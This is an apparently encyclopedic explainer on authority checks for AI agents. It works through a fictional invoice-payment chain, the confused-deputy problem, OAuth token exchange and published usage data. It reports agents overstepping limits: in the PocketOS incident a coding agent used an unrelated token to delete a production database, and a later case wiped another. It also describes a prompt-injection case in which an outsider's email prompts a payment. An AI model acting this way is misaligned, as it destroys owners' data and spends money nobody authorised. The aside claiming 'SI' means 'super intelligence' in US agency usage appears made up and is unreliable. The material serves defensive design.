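# Authority checks in chains of automated actions started by one user request

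## How does one request become many separate actions?

An authority check determines, just before an automated action runs, whether the people and organisations behind it have the right to take it. Computer systems have long made such checks on people who log in and on programs whose steps a programmer wrote in advance. In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions towards a goal and a surrounding program carries them out. This complicates the checks, because a single instruction can lead the agent to read private files, call outside services and start operations in other systems without further input from the person who gave it. All the actions that result from one request form a chain.

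Deciding how much of the chain the person's instruction covers is partly an engineering problem, because someone has to build the checks and choose where to put them. It is also a legal problem, because the database or bank at the end of the chain often belongs to someone else. Both problems require knowing how the chain forms.

### The agent loop

A language model produces only text, so it needs a program around it to turn some of that text into operations. The two work in a cycle, which *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) outlines. The program gives the model a context containing standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its parameters, such as a mail search for the word "invoice". The program runs the call, on the same machine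 or at an outside service, and appends the result to the context. The model then uses the longer context to produce the next call. The cycle ends when the model answers in plain text without a tool call, and the user gets that reply.

The user's message starts only the first round. *TraceLab*, a study of coding agents by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), points out that a tool's result starts each later round.

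The model never contacts the mail server directly. It requests an action and a separate program carries it out, so a check can be placed between the two steps. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 primary sources, uses this point as its basic unit of analysis. Its definition of a tool call covers any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something, including both harmless lookups and bank transfers.

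Older business software mostly follows a fixed workflow. An ordinary accounts-payable program might match each invoice to an order, wait for a manager's approval and send the payment file to the bank. Every step and branch is in the code, so an administrator can read it and grant the program exactly the permissions it needs. An agent's complete list of steps exists only after the run. Muruaga attributes this to the model choosing each call from a context that fills up during the run with documents, tool results and messages from other agents. The same request can therefore produce different chains on different days. Some of the text in that context comes from outsiders, who can plant text for the model to follow as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection.

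### The Harlow invoice

In this invented example, Dana works in a company's purchasing department and types one sentence to her agent: "Pay the open Harlow invoice and tell them when the money will arrive." Harlow is one of the company's suppliers. The agent has tools for mail, the company's databases and some outside services.

1. The agent searches Dana's mailbox for messages from Harlow. Dana named no place to look, so the model decided on the mailbox. The step touches the company's mail server.
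2. The agent opens a message and reads the attached invoice, which asks for 18,400 euros. The model decided which message holds "the open invoice". The step touches the mail server again, and it brings text that Harlow wrote into the context.
3. The agent queries the purchase-order database to see whether the company ordered the goods. The model decided on this precaution too, and the step touches an internal database.
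4. The agent buys a credit report on Harlow from an outside data provider. Dana did not ask for one. The model decided to buy it, and the step touches another company's service and costs money.
5. The agent hands the payment to a payments sub-agent, a second agent that takes over part of the task. The sub-agent calls the bank and orders the transfer of 18,400 euros. The first agent's model decided on the hand-over, and the sub-agent's model filled in the details of the bank call. The step touches the bank's payment service.
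6. The bank's confirmation triggers a ledger entry and a new cash forecast. No model decided this. Finance staff set up the rules for it, possibly years earlier, and the step touches the accounting and forecasting software.
7. The agent emails Harlow the date on which the money will arrive, which the sub-agent passed back from the bank. Dana decided that Harlow should hear the date, while the model chose the address and the wording. The step touches the mail server, this time to send.

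Dana's sentence names two actions, the payment and the message, but the seven steps that carry it out contain nine. The agent makes six tool calls (search, read, query, purchase, hand-over, email), the sub-agent makes one to the bank, and the finance software adds two operations. The systems belong to Dana's employer, the data provider and the bank. Much smaller tasks also cross system boundaries. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes an agent that writes tests for a piece of software. The agent reads a design document on a shared drive and later passes the finished code to another agent for submission. That task involves one permission system for documents and another for the code repository, and the actor changes partway through.

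Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). These shares are rough estimates because a model classified the decisions from transcripts, and they apply only to work with a coding agent. The decisions in Dana's chain divide in much the same way, and an execution decision at step 4 involves spending her employer's money.

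### How a chain grows

The simplest way for a chain to grow is in sequence. Each round of the loop adds a call, and the result helps determine the next call. Dana's agent has to find the message before it can read the invoice, and read the invoice before it can identify which order to look up.

A chain can also branch through parallel calls and sub-agents. The model may put several calls into one message when none of them needs another's result. For example, the agent could query the purchase-order database and buy the credit report at the same time. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a dataset of agents that search and read material to propose research ideas, messages with tool calls contained a median of three calls and a maximum of 13. Coding agents seem to do this less. Zhu and colleagues found an average of 1.2 tool calls per round. A sub-agent adds its own loop, with its own context and often different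 tools, and it may hand work to further sub-agents. The payment appears to Dana's agent as one call with one result, however many calls the sub-agent makes in between.

Follow-on operations extend the chain beyond the agents. The accounting software posts the ledger entry in response to a confirmation, and nothing about the entry returns to the agent's context. A log of every tool call by the agent and the sub-agent would include the transfer and the email, but not the ledger entry or the forecast. Tracing the whole chain also requires the accounting software's records.

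Branching can make the numbers large. Suppose that the request sets off b calls, that each of these sets off b more, and that this goes on for d levels. Level 1 then has b calls, level 2 has b², and level d has b^d. The total is

b + b² + ... + b^d = b(b^d − 1)/(b − 1), for b greater than 1.

If each step starts three calls (b = 3) and there are three levels (d = 3), the total is 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 calls. Of these, 27 are on the last level, furthest from anything the user said. A fourth level would bring the total to 120. With b = 1, the calls form a single sequence and the total is d.

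Real chains are much less regular, mainly because most calls, such as reading a file, trigger no further actions. Calls that the model sends together also do not multiply as the formula assumes, because their results all return to the same loop. Three rounds of three calls therefore make nine calls. To get 39, each call would have to start three more, which happens only with sub-agents and services that have follow-on operations.

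Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, found little delegation or branching in two weeks of traffic (11.7 million model calls) on a large platform for general-purpose agents. Hand-overs to sub-agents made up 1.7% of tool calls, and in 82.1% of sessions the graph of model calls was never more than one call wide. The median session was two model calls deep, but the 99th percentile was 208. When two model calls branched off from the same earlier call, their running times overlapped in only 0.225% of cases. This figure covers only model calls, not tool calls that one message sends as a batch, so it does not contradict the batches in *IdeaTrail*.

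### How long chains are in practice

Two further sources provide evidence about the length of chains. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a dataset of 28,487,431 tool calls by cloud coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 121 million model calls from four Microsoft 365 applications. The sources count different things. A model call is one round of the loop and may contain no tool call or several, and a session can include many user requests.

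| Source | Setting | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Coding agents of 43 developers | Tool calls per request | Mean 10.8, median 2, 99th percentile 113 |
| Anthropic | Claude Code | Actions per prompt | Mean about 10, sometimes over 100 |
| *AgentLogs* | Cloud coding agents on GitHub | Tool calls per session with a non-empty log | Mean 45.6 |
| Arya and colleagues | Deep Research, a research agent | Model calls per user turn | Mean 9.38 |
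| Arya and colleagues | Enterprise Chat, a workplace chatbot | Model calls per user turn | Mean 2.49 |
| Zheng and colleagues | General-purpose agents, tasks that a user started | Model calls per task | Median 2, 90th percentile 12, 99th percentile 39 |

Where a source gives both a mean and a median, the two are far apart, because most requests need a couple of calls or none while a minority set off very long chains. That minority matters to anyone designing checks because it accounts for most of the activity. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the busiest 5% of sessions made 56.1% of all model calls. The number of actions also varies with the user's expertise. Prompts set off about five actions in sessions that Anthropic rated as novice and 12 in expert sessions. Three of the five sources cover only coding agents, and none isolates payment work like Dana's, so "about ten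 actions" for her kind of task would be a guess.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code works in a turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It declined somewhat after mid-January, and the study ends in February. Running time is a poor substitute for a count of actions because, as Anthropic notes, a faster model finishes the same work sooner and sub-agents let more work happen at once.

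For the same study, the company sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, and a model classed 0.8% of them as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The study could not link these calls into chains, so the 0.8% is a share of individual calls, not of chains. If irreversible calls were spread randomly, about 30% of 45-call chains would contain at least one. That figure is only an illustration, because the calls are not spread randomly, and an agent that edits files all day may never make an irreversible one. Dana's chain includes an irreversible call every time it runs to the end, because she asked for the email.

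Some chains begin without a fresh request. Zheng and colleagues found that automated activation started 35.8% of the tasks on their platform. Much of that work repeated, typically at intervals of half an hour or less. If Dana told her agent to pay Harlow's invoices whenever they came in, her instruction might be months old when a payment left the bank.

### How many tools there are

An agent's tools limit what its chains of actions can reach. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools from Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026). Stein counted tools on public servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which services and programs can offer tools to agents. He found 73,338 candidate servers on GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. He removed duplicates and servers without any stars (GitHub's mark of approval), then used a language model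 to check that each remaining entry was an MCP server. This left 19,388 servers with clearly described tools, about nine tools on each. The tools date from November 2024 to February 2026.

About half of the tools (50.6%) only read data, 13.4% analyse it, and 36.0% change something outside the agent, such as a file or an account. Surapani and colleagues mention that the share of tools that act is increasing, but the rise Stein reports is in their share of downloads, which went from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. He had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and a download records an installation, not whether an agent ever called the tool. The total also leaves out private tools that companies build for themselves, and an agent at Dana's employer would probably depend on several of these.

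### The terms of access control

The study of who may do what in a computer system is called access control, and its basic terms all apply to Dana's chain.

A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority counts in deciding whether an action may go ahead. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals of an agent system in five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the services that the tools reach. In this example, they are Dana, her employer, her agent, the payments sub-agent, and services such as the mail server and the bank. These layers can conflict, for example when Dana asks for something that company policy forbids, or when the company connects the agent to a tool that Dana has no permission to use. The principal that performs the action also changes along the chain. Ibrahim and Li observe that it may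 be a human, an agent that acts for a human, or an agent that another agent started.

A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. Dana's agent holds one for her mailbox and another for the purchase-order database, and the payments sub-agent holds one for the bank. (A token is a credential that is usually short-lived and can state who holds it, for whom and for what.)

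Authentication establishes who is calling. When the sub-agent presents its key, the bank can conclude that the caller is the payments sub-agent of Dana's employer. Ibrahim and Li define authorisation as the process of determining whether a principal may perform an action on a resource. At step 5, the action is a transfer of 18,400 euros and the resource is the company's account. Identifying the caller does not settle whether this transfer, for this invoice, at Dana's request, should go through.

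Scope is the set of actions and resources that a credential or grant of authority covers. A mailbox credential whose scope is "read Dana's messages" covers steps 1 and 2 but not step 7, where the agent has to send a message. Scopes let a person give a program part of her access without giving it her password.

Authority is the right to perform a given action on a given resource for a given principal. A working credential does not prove that its holder has that right. If the sub-agent's bank key covers every payment from the company's account, it will also work for a transfer of 184,000 euros to a supplier Dana has never heard of.

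## Why is permission at the start not enough?

The simplest way to control Dana's agent would be to set all its permissions before it starts. Her employer would issue credentials for the mail server, the databases and the bank. Dana would then type her instruction, and any action the credentials allow would go ahead. This can work well for a program with a fixed list of steps.

Permission given at the start has four weaknesses when a model chooses the steps as it goes. Nobody knows in advance what the steps will be. Some steps need authority the user does not have. Text the model reads along the way can redirect it. And one broad credential can let a mistake affect systems unrelated to the task.

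### Complete mediation and least privilege

The case for checking each action goes back to the shared computers of the 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for systems whose users should not all have the same rights. One, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The rule covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it depends on a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Permission at the start has a further defect, because Dana's agent reaches the bank with an approval given before anyone had proposed this transfer.

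Another of the eight principles, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. In the tutorial's airline example of differing rights, a reservations clerk can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding clerk can also print the passenger list for his flights. The airline may keep the list from the reservations clerk so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

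An agent system needs both limited credentials and a check on each action. The payments sub-agent must be able to pay, so even a tightly limited credential can still allow a wrong payment. Checking each payment achieves little if the sub-agent holds a second key that bypasses the check.

### Hardy's compiler

A check at every access can still fail if it covers the wrong thing. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, which Hardy calls a nearly true story with inessential details changed. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

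Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The write passed the operating system's check because the compiler's licence was valid for every file in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

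Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's rights for writing the customer's output and its own licence for writing the statistics, but it could not specify which applied to a given write. Such a program is a confused deputy, meaning that someone can lead it to use its own privileges to produce a result they have no right to.

The problem was hard to fix. The compiler could not refuse all writes to SYSX, because some customers might have legitimate access to that directory. Protecting only the billing file was not enough, because SYSX held other sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The rule for opening a file grew to fourteen logical operators, and each new restriction broke some legitimate program.

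Hardy's own remedy was to replace such checks with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler keeps a separate one for its statistics. A customer with no right to the billing file has no capability to give the compiler for that file, so the attack cannot start and no separate authority check is needed.

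Surapani and colleagues regard this as a way to remove confused-deputy failures in agents by design, though they found no agent framework that applies it all the way from the user to the final service. Checks would probably still be needed, because capabilities remove only the powers that a task does not need. Dana's agent needs the power to send email for step 7, and a planted instruction could still lead the model to send the wrong message.

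### Steps that nobody has chosen yet

Dana's sentence states a goal, but a machine enforcing her permission would need a list of limits: which operations, on which files or accounts, to which recipients, until when, and whether the agent may pass work on. Surapani and colleagues find the same gap in requests such as "triage these tickets". The usual software permissions help little, because a permission to send email doesn't specify the recipient or the task.

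Anyone who grants permission in advance must therefore approve a broad category of actions. Suppose Dana had agreed, when the company installed the agent, to let it use outside data services. Her agreement would cover the credit report at step 4, although she could not have known then that the agent would buy one on Harlow, what it would cost or whether the payment required it. Surapani and colleagues call this front-loaded authorisation. They consider it weaker than the ordinary consent screen that gives an app access to an account, because the sequence of calls is unknown when the user agrees.

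Two common substitutes help only partly. A company can give the agent fewer tools, but each remaining tool is as powerful as before, and a permitted call can still contain a harmful amount or address. It can also log everything and check the log later, which helps an investigator but does not recover money that has left the account. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms restrict the kinds of tools and services an agent can reach, but according to the review, their credentials do not record which user's task justifies a call.

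### Steps that belong to someone else

Dana could not authorise the whole chain even with perfect foresight. Saltzer and Schroeder define unauthorised use as use against the wishes of whoever controls the information, and they note that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. In Dana's chain, control of the information passes from one party to another several times.

| Action | Whose authority it needs | What Dana's sentence supplies |
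|---|---|---|
| Search and read her mail | Dana, within her employer's rules | Implied permission |
| Query the purchase orders | The employer, which decides who has access | A reason to look |
| Buy the credit report | Whoever controls the budget, and the data provider, which sets the terms of use | Nothing explicit |
| Transfer 18,400 euros | The employer, through whoever may approve payments | A request |
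| Post the ledger entry and update the forecast | The finance department, which set up the rules | Nothing |
| Email Harlow | Dana, within her employer's rules | An explicit instruction |

Suppose that purchasing staff may approve payments of up to 10,000 euros and that a finance manager must approve anything larger. Dana's request is genuine and the agent has understood it correctly, but the transfer still lacks an approval. Asking Dana to confirm would not supply it, because the missing authority belongs to the manager. (Whether her consent can bind the data provider or the bank is a question of agency law, which a later section covers.)

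Hand-overs between agents make this harder to notice. Surapani and colleagues describe a main agent that passes only part of the user's task to a sub-agent. The sub-agent then calls a service with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. A bank that receives such a call has no information about Dana or her 10,000-euro limit.

### Text that borrows the user's authority

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a problem of authority, while security researchers often treat it as a weakness of the model. An outsider who sends an email has no authority to start a payment, but once the model acts on the email, the payment goes out under the user's name. They illustrate this with a constructed case.

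A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. The agent opens a message in which an outsider has requested a payment. It passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The sub-agent's credential is valid for payments, so the payment tool makes the payment. The payment service can confirm who is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call or that the user never agreed to any payment.

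Like the file name that Hardy's customer typed, the email determines the target for a program with more rights than the person who supplied it. Surapani and colleagues point to three differences from the compiler case. A language model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on everything in its context. The authority is spread over several people, programs and services. The hostile request arrives inside a document or a tool's result, whereas the compiler's customer had to enter a command.

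In the example, the payment tool could have refused the order if the hand-over had included the read-only limit, and nobody would have needed to recognise the email as an attack. Training can make a model less likely to follow planted instructions, and the review considers it a useful first filter. But training cannot guarantee that a model will resist every possible text, and it leaves no record of a decision. The review therefore leaves the final decision to a component outside the model.

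Dana's chain is a harder case because her task includes a payment, so it can't be limited to read-only access. If a thief who controls Harlow's mail account sends an invoice with a new bank account number, a rule that permits payments to Harlow may let the transfer through. The check has to compare the account number with a record that did not come from the email. A later section covers what else a check should compare.

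### How small error rates add up

An agent can also exceed its authority without any attacker, simply because the model makes a poor choice. Let p be the probability that one decision leaves the authority that the agent has, and n the number of decisions in the chain. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all of them stay within bounds is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one departure is

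1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Steps in the chain | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% |

Both error rates are illustrative assumptions. At 1%, the median coding request in Zhu and colleagues' data, with two tool calls, would have about a 2% risk of at least one error. A request at the 99th percentile, with 113 calls, would have about a 68% risk. A person who approves both requests at the start accepts very different risks and can't yet tell them apart.

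The formula depends heavily on errors being independent, but real errors are correlated. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independence a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed. In the studies it covers, failures cluster at particular stages, and runs tend either to go well or to fail completely. One cause is that later steps reuse earlier results. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a wrong identifier or a missing filter stays in the agent's working material, so the output can be internally consistent but wrong. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) similarly notes that an early mistake changes the situation in which the agent makes later decisions. Errors can also share a cause. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) treats an answer in the wrong format as a sign that the reasoning behind it may also be wrong.

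Suppose that at step 2 Dana's agent opens a Harlow invoice that the company paid last month. The purchase-order database would show that the company had ordered the goods. The agent would then pay the invoice a second time and tell Harlow when to expect money it was not owed. That one wrong choice would make most of the chain wrong, even though each later step would look reasonable given the one before.

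Correlation changes how departures are distributed across chains. With 200 steps and an average rate of 1%, there are two departures per chain on average. If they are independent, 86.6% of chains contain at least one. If they always come in groups of 20, with at most one group per chain, only 10% of chains contain any, but each of those contains 20. The table may therefore overstate how many chains go outside their authority and understate how far those chains go outside it.

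*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. A check between the two could stop the chain, provided that it does not rely on the agent's own context, which already contains the error.

The simple formula fits measured results only loosely. *Less Is More* (2026) tested chatbots that answer questions about program code. With one model, an agent that chose its own tools matched the expected result in 25.0% of cases, against 58.3% for another design. The agent took 4.8 steps on average. The study notes that 90% accuracy per step would give roughly 59% success, which it considers consistent with the gap, but 59% is far above the agent's 25.0%. If steps succeed or fail independently, a score of 25.0% implies about 75% accuracy per step. The study also cautions that it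 did not isolate compounding by experiment. All of this research measures mistakes in the task rather than how often agents exceed their authority, so the 1% could be much too high or much too low.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental businesses. The founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by its employee Abdelwahab.

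According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, it found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a single request to Railway's programming interface (API) to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the production database that customers relied on. The deletion took nine seconds and went through without any confirmation step.

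Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the API carried out an authenticated deletion immediately, with no way to undo it. A user who made the same deletion on Railway's dashboard could reverse it within 48 hours.

We rely on Crane's account for what the agent was doing beforehand and why it chose to delete. Railway also says in its post that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it probably learned this from Crane. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it produced what he calls a confession, in which it claimed to have guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation of an action is weak evidence of what caused it. However, the text quotes a standing rule against destructive commands that the user has not requested, and Crane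 considers the quotation consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. If he is right, the rule was in the model's context, but nothing outside that context enforced it.

The two companies disagree about how far Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane complains that they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that tokens for a single workspace, project or environment existed, but concedes that the process of creating one did not make the choice obvious. Apart from a separate system for third-party apps, the limits he describes concern where a token works, but Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. A token for the production project alone might still have been able to delete the production volume.

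Crane wrote that the backups had been on the same volume and that the newest one he could recover was three months old. His customers spent Saturday serving people whose bookings had disappeared, while he helped them reconstruct the records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway had other backups at a separate site. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib (*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026) that his team restored the data 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message that the data was back and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API.

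Reports also disagree about the date of the deletion, which was Friday, 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry gives that date, but Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday. Leib reports that Crane published his post on 25 April, and the post places the deletion on the previous afternoon.

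Before deleting the volume, Railway's API checked that the caller held a valid right. As in Hardy's story, it did not check whether that right belonged to this task. Several ordinary measures could have prevented the loss, including a token that worked only for domains, a delay on deletions and a rule that kept staging work away from production. The first is an example of least privilege, so the case supports narrow credentials at least as strongly as it supports a check at every step.

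The good outcome also depended on Railway's separate backups. In a similar case three months later, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and wiped it. Backups saved only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026).

### Does a request imply permission for the means?

People who delegate a task normally expect the other party to work out the details. Someone who asks an assistant to pay a bill has surely allowed the assistant to read it. On this view, Dana's sentence already permits whatever the payment reasonably requires, and further checks only take back authority she has delegated. If she had to approve all seven tool calls in the chain, delegating would save her little effort over paying Harlow herself.

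Asking for approval too often can also make a system less safe. Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead people to approve mechanically or to grant broad permissions that the system remembers. Saltzer and Schroeder had already made ease of use one of their eight principles, arguing that people must be able to apply protection routinely and correctly.

This is a strong argument against constantly questioning the user, but most authority checks don't need to involve the user. When the agent searches Dana's mailbox, a program can compare the call with a rule that allows the agent to read her mail for this task, and let it through without her noticing. A chain of 50 calls can pass 50 checks with the user asked only once or not at all. A later section covers when a person should be asked.

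Implied permission also has limits. It covers the means a task requires and perhaps some that are merely useful, though Dana's employer may reasonably object to paying for a credit report on a supplier it has used for years. It cannot cover anything Dana had no right to permit, such as a payment above her limit. Something has to determine whether an action falls within these limits, and the model that proposed the action is badly placed to do so. At PocketOS, according to Abdelwahab, the agent judged deletion to be a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. If the agent's judgement were enough to establish implied permission, the deletion would have counted as authorised.

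The harder part of the objection is how to write down the limits. Nobody can list in advance every legitimate way to pay an invoice, and Hardy's fourteen operators are an example of what can happen to a system that keeps adding conditions. Saltzer and Schroeder would refuse any access that no rule permits, because people soon notice a wrongful refusal but may miss a wrongful permission. An agent constantly meets actions that nobody foresaw, so this default would often stop it in the middle of useful work. Such interruptions are easy to justify for a bank transfer or a deletion, but much harder for a search of Dana's own mailbox.

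## How is authority passed from the user to each step?

The bank can apply Dana's limits to a payment only if it knows that the payment is being made on her behalf. By step 5 of the Harlow chain, her sentence has passed through two language models, and the bank receives a request with a credential attached. That credential, or a record the bank can look up, has to contain anything the bank needs to know about Dana, her 10,000-euro limit or a manager's approval.

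Each hand-over in the chain has to pass on who is acting for whom and what they may do. Published standards cover the first fairly well. The second is much less settled for chains with more than one hand-over, and most proposals for it date from 2026.

### Three ways to reach the bank

The simplest arrangement is a shared service account. Dana's employer gets one key from the bank, and all of its automated programs use it. The bank can tell that an order came from the company's software, but not which program sent it or whether any person asked for it. If one program misbehaves, the company has to replace the key for all of them.

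The agent could instead use Dana's login. The bank then treats the agent's requests as Dana's, so any limit it has on file for her applies automatically. But the bank can't tell the agent's orders from ones Dana typed, and the agent can also do everything else her login allows, such as adding new payees.

The third option is for the agent to have its own identity and present proof that it is acting for Dana. The bank sees both identities, so it can apply Dana's limit, set a lower one for software, and block the agent without locking Dana out.

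| What the bank wants to know | Shared account | Dana's login | Agent's own identity, for Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which person is behind the order? | Unknown | Dana | Dana |
| Did she or a program send it? | A program | Unknown | A program |
| Which program? | Unknown | Unknown | The payments sub-agent |
| Who loses access if the bank blocks the sender? | Every program on the account | Dana and her agent | The sub-agent only |
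| Did Dana ask for this payment? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown from the identities alone |

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls the second arrangement impersonation and the third delegation. A program that impersonates Dana has her rights within some defined context, and the recipient cannot tell the program from Dana. A token that names only Dana can still be limited to one task or a single use, so impersonation can give the program less access than her password would.

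The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a project on these arrangements in 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from February, describes the project. The paper asked industry and government how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

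NIST then described problems in early deployments in a blog post of 27 August, which the Japanese technology site @IT covers in *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. When users share their own credentials with an agent, it is hard to tell who carried out an action, which matters most for financial transactions and medical records. Long-lived keys may end up as plain text in settings files and logs, where a thief can copy them. An agent with all of a person's rights may unexpectedly delete data or code. It may also find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access, as the PocketOS agent did with the token it found in an unrelated file. Agents that run on a person's own computer under that person's account are also hard to list in a central register.

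In October NIST followed with ten principles for agent identity systems. They treat each agent as an accountable identity of its own, separate from the people and systems it works for, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. Both the August post and the October principles reflect the agency's judgement, and neither news account has figures on how common each arrangement is. The project is still open. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of the NIST centre in charge, offers a summary of the comments on the concept paper and invites more. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.)

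An agent with a separate identity needs a first credential before it can request others. Surapani and colleagues recommend that this credential prove only which program is running. The agent gets the right to act later, after a check of the user, the policy and the requested call. They also compare six kinds of credential and find none sufficient alone. A static key proves only that the caller has the key. A login record identifies a person, and a credential for a running program identifies that program, but neither establishes what task the person approved.

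Even a well-identified agent can change while keeping the same name. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that was approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments. The agent can now do more, although nobody installed new software, so they would require fresh approval when its tools change.

### Five layers of principals

Surapani and colleagues number their five layers of principals from 0 to 4: Dana, her employer, her agent, the payments sub-agent and the services. Authority should pass down the layers and shrink on the way. The layers are in order, but the route isn't fixed, since one agent may delegate to several others and two branches may meet again at the same agent.

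The review separates the path of authority from the path of information. Harlow's invoice enters the chain through the mail server at layer 4 and travels up to Dana's agent at layer 2, which then sends an instruction down to layer 3. The mail server is therefore both a resource that needs protection and a source of unvetted text. At step 5, a check has to consider both how much authority reached the sub-agent from above and whether the material that prompted the payment should have been allowed to prompt it.

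In this model, legitimate authority comes from the human user, and every later action should stay within what that person delegated. This fits Dana's mailbox better than her employer's bank account. The employer at layer 1 can also forbid what a user asks for, so the sub-agent should have authority to make only payments that Dana requested and her employer's rules allow.

### Exchanging one token for another

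OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets apps request a user's permission to do things such as read their calendar. An authorisation server issues the app a token, which the calendar service accepts. In RFC 8693, Jones and colleagues extend OAuth 2.0 so that a program can exchange one token for another that suits the next step. RFCs are numbered documents published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

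Suppose for the moment that the bank trusts the authorisation server of Dana's employer. Step 5 could then work as follows.

1. Dana's agent calls the payments sub-agent and presents a token that names Dana as the person it acts for.
2. The sub-agent sends an exchange request to the authorisation server. It includes the token it has just received as the `subject_token` and proof of its own identity as the `actor_token`, with a label for the type of each. It can also name the service where it will use the new token and the scope it wants.
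3. The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy on who may act for whom. It can also require the sub-agent to log in. Without that login, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others.
4. The server returns a new token and states how to use it. It should also state how many seconds the token will last, and it must state the scope if that differs from the one requested. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts 60 seconds.
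5. The sub-agent sends the new token to the bank with the payment order.

Such a token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed list of named facts called claims. This one would suit the Harlow payment, with plain names where real systems use longer identifiers:

```json
{
  "iss": "employer-login",
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "exp": 1791367500,
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "payments",
  "act": {
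    "sub": "payments-subagent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "danas-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

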